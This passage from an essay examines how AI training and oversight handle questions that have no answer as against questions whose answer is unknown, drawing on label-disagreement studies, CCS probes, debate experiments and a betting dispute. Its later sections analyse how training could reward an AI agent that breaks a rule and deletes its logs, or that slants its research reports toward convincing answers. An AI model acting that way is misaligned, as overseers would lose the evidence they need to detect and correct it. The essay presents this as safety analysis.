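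Kohli found that a model needed 20 to 50 people per item to learn which items were contested, although about 10 were enough for most of the improvement in matching the overall spread. Small panels are too noisy to show which items are contested. Even if nine people in ten would say yes, a panel of five splits three to two about 8 per cent of the time. Where a dataset already has several votes per item, using them can take little extra work. Bisharat and colleagues got most of the benefit by adjusting a finished model's probabilities, without retraining it.

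A model that expresses the right amount of doubt may score worse for it. A common score, expected calibration error, compares a model's confidence with how often its answer matches the majority label. Suppose annotators split 62, 25 and 13 per cent on each of ten sentence pairs. A model that gives the majority answer 62 per cent confidence each time matches the majority label on all ten, so it is scored as underconfident by 38 points. A model that gives the same answers with 100 per cent confidence scores perfectly. In Kohli's experiment, the models trained on majority labels had an error of 0.036 and those trained on soft labels 0.098, although the soft-label models were closer to the 100 people on every measure that used all their answers. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites an argument by Baan and colleagues that this score is not well defined when annotators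 genuinely disagree, because there is no single correct label to compare with.

Singh and colleagues go further and argue that when people legitimately disagree, the spread of their answers is the correct target. That is true if we want to know what people would say. But one of their examples is a photograph that could reasonably be labelled as a cat or a dog. The animal was one or the other, and the annotators split because the picture is poor. When people split over whether a message is polite, there may be nothing further to find out. Soft labels preserve information that a vote discards, but a label of 0.6 and 0.4 looks the same in both cases, so developers still have to record separately what kind of question it was.

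The same problem affects how developers train chatbots. They often ask people which of two replies is better and use the answers to train a *reward model*, which then scores the chatbot's replies during training. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators disagreed on 39 per cent of pairs in one such dataset and 24 per cent in another. In one pair about whether gold or silver makes a better gift, for example, one reply had 356 words and the other had 53, and people differ in how much they want to read. Errors in the replies played a part in only 14 and 24 per cent of the disagreements the researchers examined.

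Reward models trained on these data favoured one reply about as strongly when people had disagreed as when they had agreed, even when trained on every individual vote. Language models used as judges also consistently picked a winner, which penalised chatbots that asked for clarification when a request was unclear. A reward model that predicted a range of scores instead of a single score was better at recognising pairs of replies that people disagreed about. Yet according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major public preference datasets either have a single annotator per comparison or merge several annotators' answers into one label.

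### Why credit for "I don't know" is not enough

Developers could instead let the system decline, using Arora and colleagues' scheme with a reward of, say, 0.5 for "I don't know". Suppose the system has learned that 55 per cent of people would call Tom tall. If the majority of a panel of five sets the label, "yes" gets an average reward of 0.59, more than "I don't know" gets. With a panel of 101, the average rises to 0.84, so asking more people increases the reward for the unfounded answer.

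To make "I don't know" the better choice, the developers would have to give it a reward of more than 0.84. But then a system that was 80 per cent sure of the date of a battle would also do better to say "I don't know". So no single reward for "I don't know" would lead the system to withhold a verdict on Tom and still give answers that are probably right.

If the system did say "I don't know" about Tom, a user would infer that better information would help. She might measure him, but learning that he is 181 cm tall wouldn't settle the question. The system needs a different kind of answer, such as "He's a borderline case, tall by some ordinary standards and not by others." For that answer to earn credit, the dataset needs a label for questions where neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. With this answer, a user choosing someone to reach a high shelf can stop asking whether Tom is tall and ask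 how far he can reach.

### A method that demands an answer

Some researchers have tried to avoid labels altogether, because they want to find out what a model knows even where people can't check it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a well-known method called contrast-consistent search. They wrote each yes-or-no question out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and had the model process both versions. They then trained a probe to turn the numbers inside the network into two credences: *p*, that "Yes" is right, and *q*, that "No" is right. The probe never saw a correct answer. It learned by reducing this cost, added up over all the questions:

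cost = (*p* − (1 − *q*))² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

The first term is zero when the credences add up to 1. With that term alone, a probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 and 0.5 to every question, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, which is small only when at least one credence is close to 0. The table gives the loss for several pairs of credences.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | First term | Second term | Cost |
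|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of "yes", rightly or wrongly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An epistemicist about Tom | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| A fair coin under a cup | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Secretive Sam's wealth, on Field's proposal | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Joe's wealth, on Field's proposal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The method gives no penalty for certainty, even when it is mistaken, and a penalty of 0.25 for admitting ignorance. The credences that Field recommends when there is no answer get a penalty of 1, so the method pushes the probe towards one verdict or the other on Joe.

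Burns and colleagues describe the second term as imposing "the law of excluded middle (every statement must be either true or false)". The principle in brackets is bivalence, and the term is stricter than either principle. Someone who accepts both but hasn't looked at the coin under the cup should still have a credence of 0.5 in heads, and the term penalises her for being unsure. Burns and colleagues did limit the method to questions with "a well-defined answer", on which it was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the best method of asking the models directly.

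Later work raised doubts about what the probe finds. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any way of sorting questions into two groups can achieve the lowest possible loss. Suppose a probe gives (1, 0) to every question with an even number of letters and (0, 1) to the rest. Both terms of the loss are zero for every question, though the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is correct. The proof doesn't show that training would produce such a probe, so they also ran experiments. The probes were supposed to sort film reviews into positive and negative, but each review had an added sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes learned to detect Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

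Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the method on nine datasets with the model Llama 2. Its accuracy ranged from 100 per cent on simple comparisons to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, on two harder datasets. They then tested each term alone on five datasets where the method worked well. Accuracy stayed between 81 and 100 per cent with only the term that demands confidence, but fell to between 60 and 70 per cent with only the term that makes the credences add up. The confidence term seems to steer the probe towards whatever varies most in the network's numbers. That is often truth when researchers have built the dataset around true and false statements, but with borderline cases it could be anything.

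*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even this method needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried a dataset without them, mixing solutions to school mathematics problems, which are right or wrong, with political claims about what ought to be done. They wanted methods to give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics, but none of the methods that worked without labels for these tasks did so reliably. Several ranked right solutions above wrong ones fairly well but were about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is unrealistic, and someone who believes in objective moral truths would say that some of the political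 claims do have answers.

For comparison, they also set up two methods that had the right labels. One learned from examples that labeled political claims "indeterminate", and the other was a probe trained to give those claims a score of 0.5. The probe should also give 0.5 to the claim that a coin hidden under a cup is heads up, even though that question has an answer. The label "indeterminate" can mean that there is no answer.

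### The president's suit

Forced answers can also cost people money. In 2025, users of Polymarket, a website for betting on yes-or-no questions, bet on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He then appeared in Europe in an outfit that some bettors called a suit and others did not. According to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*, more than $160 million depended on the definition of the word.

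The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market first settled as "yes" on 1 July. Other bettors disputed this, and the question went to UMA, a service through which holders of a cryptocurrency vote on contested results. UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, and it ruled "no" again. People who had bet on "yes" accused large holders of manipulating the vote, and one said that articles in reputable media had been more than enough to settle the question as "yes". Craig's report for DL News quotes the defence that voters have a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules.

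The bettors could see what the president was wearing, and a closer look at the jacket would not have settled the argument. If the outfit was a borderline case of a suit, neither "yes" nor "no" was right. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the shares of the vote on 4 July: 93.25 per cent for "no", 5.44 per cent for "yes", 1.30 per cent for "not yet", and 0.02 per cent for "Unknown / 50-50". The near-unanimous vote may not be strong evidence for "no", because many voters may have been following the ruling from May. The fourth option was the closest to "there is no right answer", but its label described the answer as unknown.

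The prices also show how people learn to predict the labellers. Shares in "yes", which would pay a dollar if "yes" won, never sold for more than 20 cents in the final days. Traders who knew the earlier rulings were forecasting UMA's decision, and they were right. If a forecasting system were trained on this question, its data would record the answer as "no" without showing that the result depended on a vote about a word. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) reported that anonymous traders, rather than objective facts, sometimes decide such outcomes. Annulling the question, as forecasters do when they can't resolve one, would have avoided recording a false fact, though it would have disappointed the people who had bet on "no".

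### When practice needs an answer

One objection is that people often have to decide anyway. Even when a case is borderline, a moderator must either remove a comment or leave it up, a court must convict the cyclist or acquit her, and a betting site must pay somebody.

They don't have to, because they can *stipulate* an answer by setting a rule for their own purposes. Suppose a clothing company decides that "tall" sizes are for men of 180 cm or more. Under that rule, Tom is tall, and anyone with a tape measure can check it. The company hasn't discovered anything about the ordinary word "tall", and it doesn't need to claim that it has. But its label becomes misleading if it goes into a dataset simply as the answer to "Is Tom tall?". Developers can avoid this by keeping the question, the answer and the basis for the answer together.

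| Question | Recorded answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Is Tom at least 180 cm tall? | Yes | Measurement |
| Would most people in this town call him tall? | Yes, 55 per cent would | Survey |
| Is he tall under the company's rule? | Yes | Rule of 180 cm, adopted this year |
| Is he tall? | Neither yes nor no | Borderline case |

A system trained on these rows could tell a customer which size to buy, and tell anyone else who asked that Tom is a borderline case. If the company moved its limit to 183 cm, the developers would need to change only the third row. If they had recorded all four answers as "tall: yes", they wouldn't know which ones to correct.

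Writing down a rule is not enough if the rule leaves cases open. Researchers distinguish datasets whose annotators follow a rubric from those whose annotators give their own opinion. Bisharat and colleagues' annotators had a rubric with examples, but the panels still agreed unanimously on only 4.1 per cent of the comments. Most of those labels are therefore not stipulated answers in the way the clothing size is, because the rubric left gaps that the annotators filled by habit. Before recording a label as stipulated, developers could ask two people to apply the rule separately and check whether either had to use their own judgement.

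## What goes wrong when an unknowable answer is treated as no answer?

People can mistakenly treat a question that has an answer as if it had none. An overseer who does this stops looking for real errors, and she may give the people and systems she oversees a reason to hide evidence. The mistake is tempting when nobody can check the answer, because nobody will discover a wrong verdict.

### When the overseer's verdict defines the truth

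Suppose a company wants to train a language model to write long contracts, but nobody has time to read them all. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces a method for such cases. One AI model sets out its reasoning step by step, a rival model looks for a faulty step, and a person judges only a small part of the reasoning. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is.

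A proof like this needs a definition of a correct answer, and in the contract example they write that "correctness is defined by human judgement". Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use the same example and a similar definition, but their method needs only one model. The model reports what people would say about each step, and a verifier checks a small sample of these reports by asking people. This works if changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change the final result. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, both methods treat human judgements as defining what is correct.

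For a contract, this may be nearly right. What a clause requires depends partly on what a court would decide, and if Hart was right, there is sometimes no answer until the court decides. But the definition fails for other subjects. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, and this belief lasted until Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* uses it as an example of mistaken expert judgement.

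A panel of physicists in 1880 would have labelled the statement "light needs a medium" correct. A spot check or a larger panel would have confirmed the label, because most physicists then believed the statement. If their verdict defined the truth, nobody could later have discovered that they were wrong.

An overseer might reach this definition by reasoning that nobody can check beyond the panel's verdict, so there is nothing further to be right about. Like Dummett's view of the past, this reasoning assumes that a statement can't be true unless somebody could recognise that it is. An overseer who believes the shopkeeper had a definite number of coins has already rejected that assumption.

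Some oversight researchers do allow for shared mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes systematic error from random noise in people's answers, which asking more often can average out. It requires a safe method to withstand both. We can't state that requirement without a standard of correctness other than what people say.

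In the model in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, each statement is true or false, but neither the AI nor the person can look up which, and the person can make mistakes when checking. Suppose each check, done properly, would expose a false claim half the time, and the person does it properly nine times in ten. In the worst case, a botched check always lets the claim through. A false claim then passes one check with probability up to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and five in a row with probability up to 0.05. Someone who took the person's verdicts as the truth would leave out the 0.9 and get 0.03 for five checks.

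If the person misunderstands the subject, the 0.9 may fall to nearly zero for some claims, and passing any number of checks shows very little about those claims. The model also leaves out statements without a definite truth value, so anyone who relies on its guarantees first has to separate the questions that have answers from those that don't.

### When experts disagree

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next, more capable agent is scheming. Someone then has to combine all the evidence into one probability, which requires judging how far an experiment on one model applies to another. Experts may disagree about that.

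An overseer might conclude that relevance is a matter of opinion. The word "relevant" is vague, but she can ask a more definite question, such as whether the new agent shares whatever made the model in the experiment hide its goal. That question very probably has an answer, even if she can't find it. The paper describes human judgement on such tasks as "systematically flawed", which makes sense only if that judgement can be wrong.

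The mistake can make an agent look much safer than it is. The paper gives the example of ten studies that all suggest the new agent isn't scheming, but that share an assumption about how agents work. Suppose each study has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If the studies go wrong independently, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on an assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading may be as high as 20 per cent.

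An overseer who thinks the experts disagree about a fact will include that 20 per cent in her estimate. If she decides the assumption is neither right nor wrong, she has nothing to be uncertain about, so she leaves the figure out. But whether the agent is safe to release may depend on that assumption.

Treating the disagreement this way also affects how the research agents learn. If reviewers accept both "relevant" and "not relevant" as reasonable, an agent gains nothing by finding out which is right. It can give whichever answer makes the rest of its report more convincing. The paper warns that training for human approval already concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them, and here reviewers would miss the error because they had already decided that neither answer was wrong.

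### Questions that drop out of testing

To test an oversight method, researchers need to know whether the judge reached the right answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that most debate experiments use questions with known answers for this reason. Subjects on which people hold strong beliefs, such as politically polarised ones, often have no objective answer to score against. On such subjects, the researchers could have shown that a debate changed people's minds, but not that it improved their judgement.

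They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about but whose facts can be checked, such as supersonic aircraft and controlled nuclear fusion. They thought debate might help even more where people's beliefs are weak. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, taking three turns each of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half of them started with a false belief about the general subject, for example that no supersonic aircraft had ever existed.

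507 people took part in five versions of the experiment. In one version, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one, and the judge could question it. The table shows the share of correct choices in three of the comparisons.

| What the human judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
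| Read a debate, then voted in groups, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first and last rows were statistically significant. But people who had read a debate were still wrong about two times in five, compared with half the time if they had guessed.

Results with language models as judges were mixed. When the researchers gave the models no belief in advance, accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent for GPT-5.2. It fell from about 85 to 79 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, though that fall could be due to chance, and from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent for the much smaller Gemma 3.

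Because the researchers knew the answers, they could see when a whole panel was wrong. For each debate, they formed panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies. In some panels, they instructed most copies to start with a true belief, and in others, with a false one. When most copies started with the false belief, majority voting kept the error. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three. When the copies discussed their answers, those in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than those in a mistaken minority. If the panel's verdict had defined the right answer, these errors would have counted as correct answers.

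Choosing questions with known answers doesn't remove every unclear case. One of the general beliefs that Carro and colleagues count as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to produce human organs, but whether that is true may depend on what counts as an organ. They also wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them.

Requiring a known answer rules out both questions that have no answer and questions whose answer nobody knows. A test of accuracy isn't weakened by leaving out questions with no answer, since no verdict on them could be accurate. But excluding questions with unknown answers is a loss, because researchers developed debate for questions on which people can't check the AI. Someone who thinks that neither kind has an answer won't notice the loss.

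Researchers can partly make up for it by hiding answers from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see, so the experimenters knew the answer to a question about it but the judge didn't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests using tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, or finished research too recent for the model to have learned about. These are only stand-ins for questions that nobody can answer.

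### Losing the records

Suppose a regulator fines a company 10 million euros if she can prove that its AI agent broke a safety rule. In one case the logs are missing, and the remaining evidence gives her a credence of 0.6 that the agent broke the rule. If she decides that there is no fact of the matter without the logs, then her credence should be 0 on Field's proposal, and the company pays nothing. If she decides that there is a fact she can't find out, she might fine the company in proportion to her credence, which comes to 6 million euros. The table shows what each rule costs, in millions of euros.

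| | Records kept | Records lost, "no answer" | Records lost, credence of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company whose agent broke the rule | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Company whose agent did not | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Under the "no answer" rule, a guilty company saves 10 million by destroying its logs. The credence rule reduces the saving to 4 million, but it also makes an innocent company pay 6 million if a disk failure destroys its logs.

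Suppose 100 companies run such agents and 20 of them break the rule. Disk failures destroy the logs of one company in twenty, so one guilty company and four innocent ones lose theirs. Five more guilty companies destroy their logs on purpose. Six of the ten companies without logs are then guilty, so the right credence that any one of them is guilty is 0.6. Charging each of the ten 6 million raises 60 million, which is what the six guilty ones owe, but the four innocent ones pay 24 million of it.

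The regulator could remove the incentive completely by charging 10 million whenever logs are missing, and the innocent companies would then pay 40 million in total. If the ten companies look the same to her, she can't charge the guilty more without charging the innocent more too. But she can make innocent losses of logs rarer by requiring every company to keep a copy with an outside body. She can check whether a company did that, and an innocent company can avoid a fine for not doing it by taking ordinary care.

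Some people will reasonably think that nobody should pay a penalty on a credence of 0.6, especially in a criminal case. Their view leads to the same payment of 0 as the "no answer" rule, but its purpose is to protect the innocent, and it doesn't imply that there is no fact about whether the breach happened. A regulator who follows it should record the breach as unproven and keep looking for copies of the logs, because people have been wrong before about which traces of the past are gone. If she recorded that there was no answer, there would seem to be nothing to correct if a copy turned up later.

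The same incentive can arise when developers train an AI agent. Suppose they penalise each breach recorded in the logs and discard any run whose logs are missing. An agent that breaks the rule and deletes its logs then scores better than one that breaks it and keeps them. The agent doesn't have to plan this, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores better. If part of the question really has no answer, such as whether a true but misleading report was a deception, the developers can separate that part and leave it unpenalised.

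### Does the distinction matter if neither kind has a label?

The distinction matters in practice, even though developers have no correct answer to train on in either case. If a question has an unknowable answer, they can still train a system on similar questions whose answers they can check, and hope that what it learns carries over.

Suppose overseers want a system that estimates whether an agent broke a rule during a run whose logs are lost. They can train it on runs with complete logs by hiding the logs and having it estimate what happened from other traces, such as file changes. They can then check its estimates against the logs. Two systems trained this way might agree about every run with logs but disagree about whether the agent broke the rule in the run without them. One of them would be wrong, and better training might have prevented the error.

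The developers could train two systems in a similar way on men who are clearly tall or clearly not, and the two might give different answers about Tom. Better training wouldn't make either of them right, because a system can classify every clear case correctly and still give either answer about him.

There is little direct evidence that training on checkable questions carries over to questions that nobody can check. The reason, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, is that we can't measure how well a system does on a task if we can't evaluate its answers. In the paper's example, developers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, so they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks look alike, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests. According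 to the paper, success on tasks like writing may not be strong evidence of carryover either, because people can judge writing well enough to train on it directly.

Some evidence comes from questions whose answers people could check later. For example, a sharper scan confirmed the 2023 reading of a Herculaneum scroll. This is encouraging, but the scan could confirm the reading only because the ink had survived.

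Other evidence comes from harder questions whose answers are known. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes simulations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged them. On 198 difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67 per cent of the right answers without change and 15 per cent of the wrong ones. On 513 questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 per cent of the right answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones. Someone who had tested Haiku only on the first set would have trusted its approval far too much on the second. A different pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the harder test, accepting 73 per cent of the right answers and 37 per cent of the wrong ones. Nobody trained these models for the test, so the results show only that a judge's reliability may not carry over to harder questions.

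Carro and colleagues ran a similar test with people. After reading a debate about one statement, judges answered a question about another statement on the same subject. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent before the debate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Lost records may also differ from the ones that survive. Of the 100 companies, 90 still have logs, and 14 of those, or about 16 per cent, broke the rule. Of the ten without logs, 60 per cent did. A system that estimated the breach rate from the surviving logs would greatly underestimate it for the companies without logs, where the regulator needs help. Hiding logs at random wouldn't reveal this problem, because the guilty companies didn't lose theirs at random.

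Developers could come closer by adapting another proposal in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to catch them. In the adapted version, one team could choose which logs to destroy to conceal breaches, while the experimenters kept a secret copy. The system would then face deliberate gaps, and the experimenters could still check its answers.
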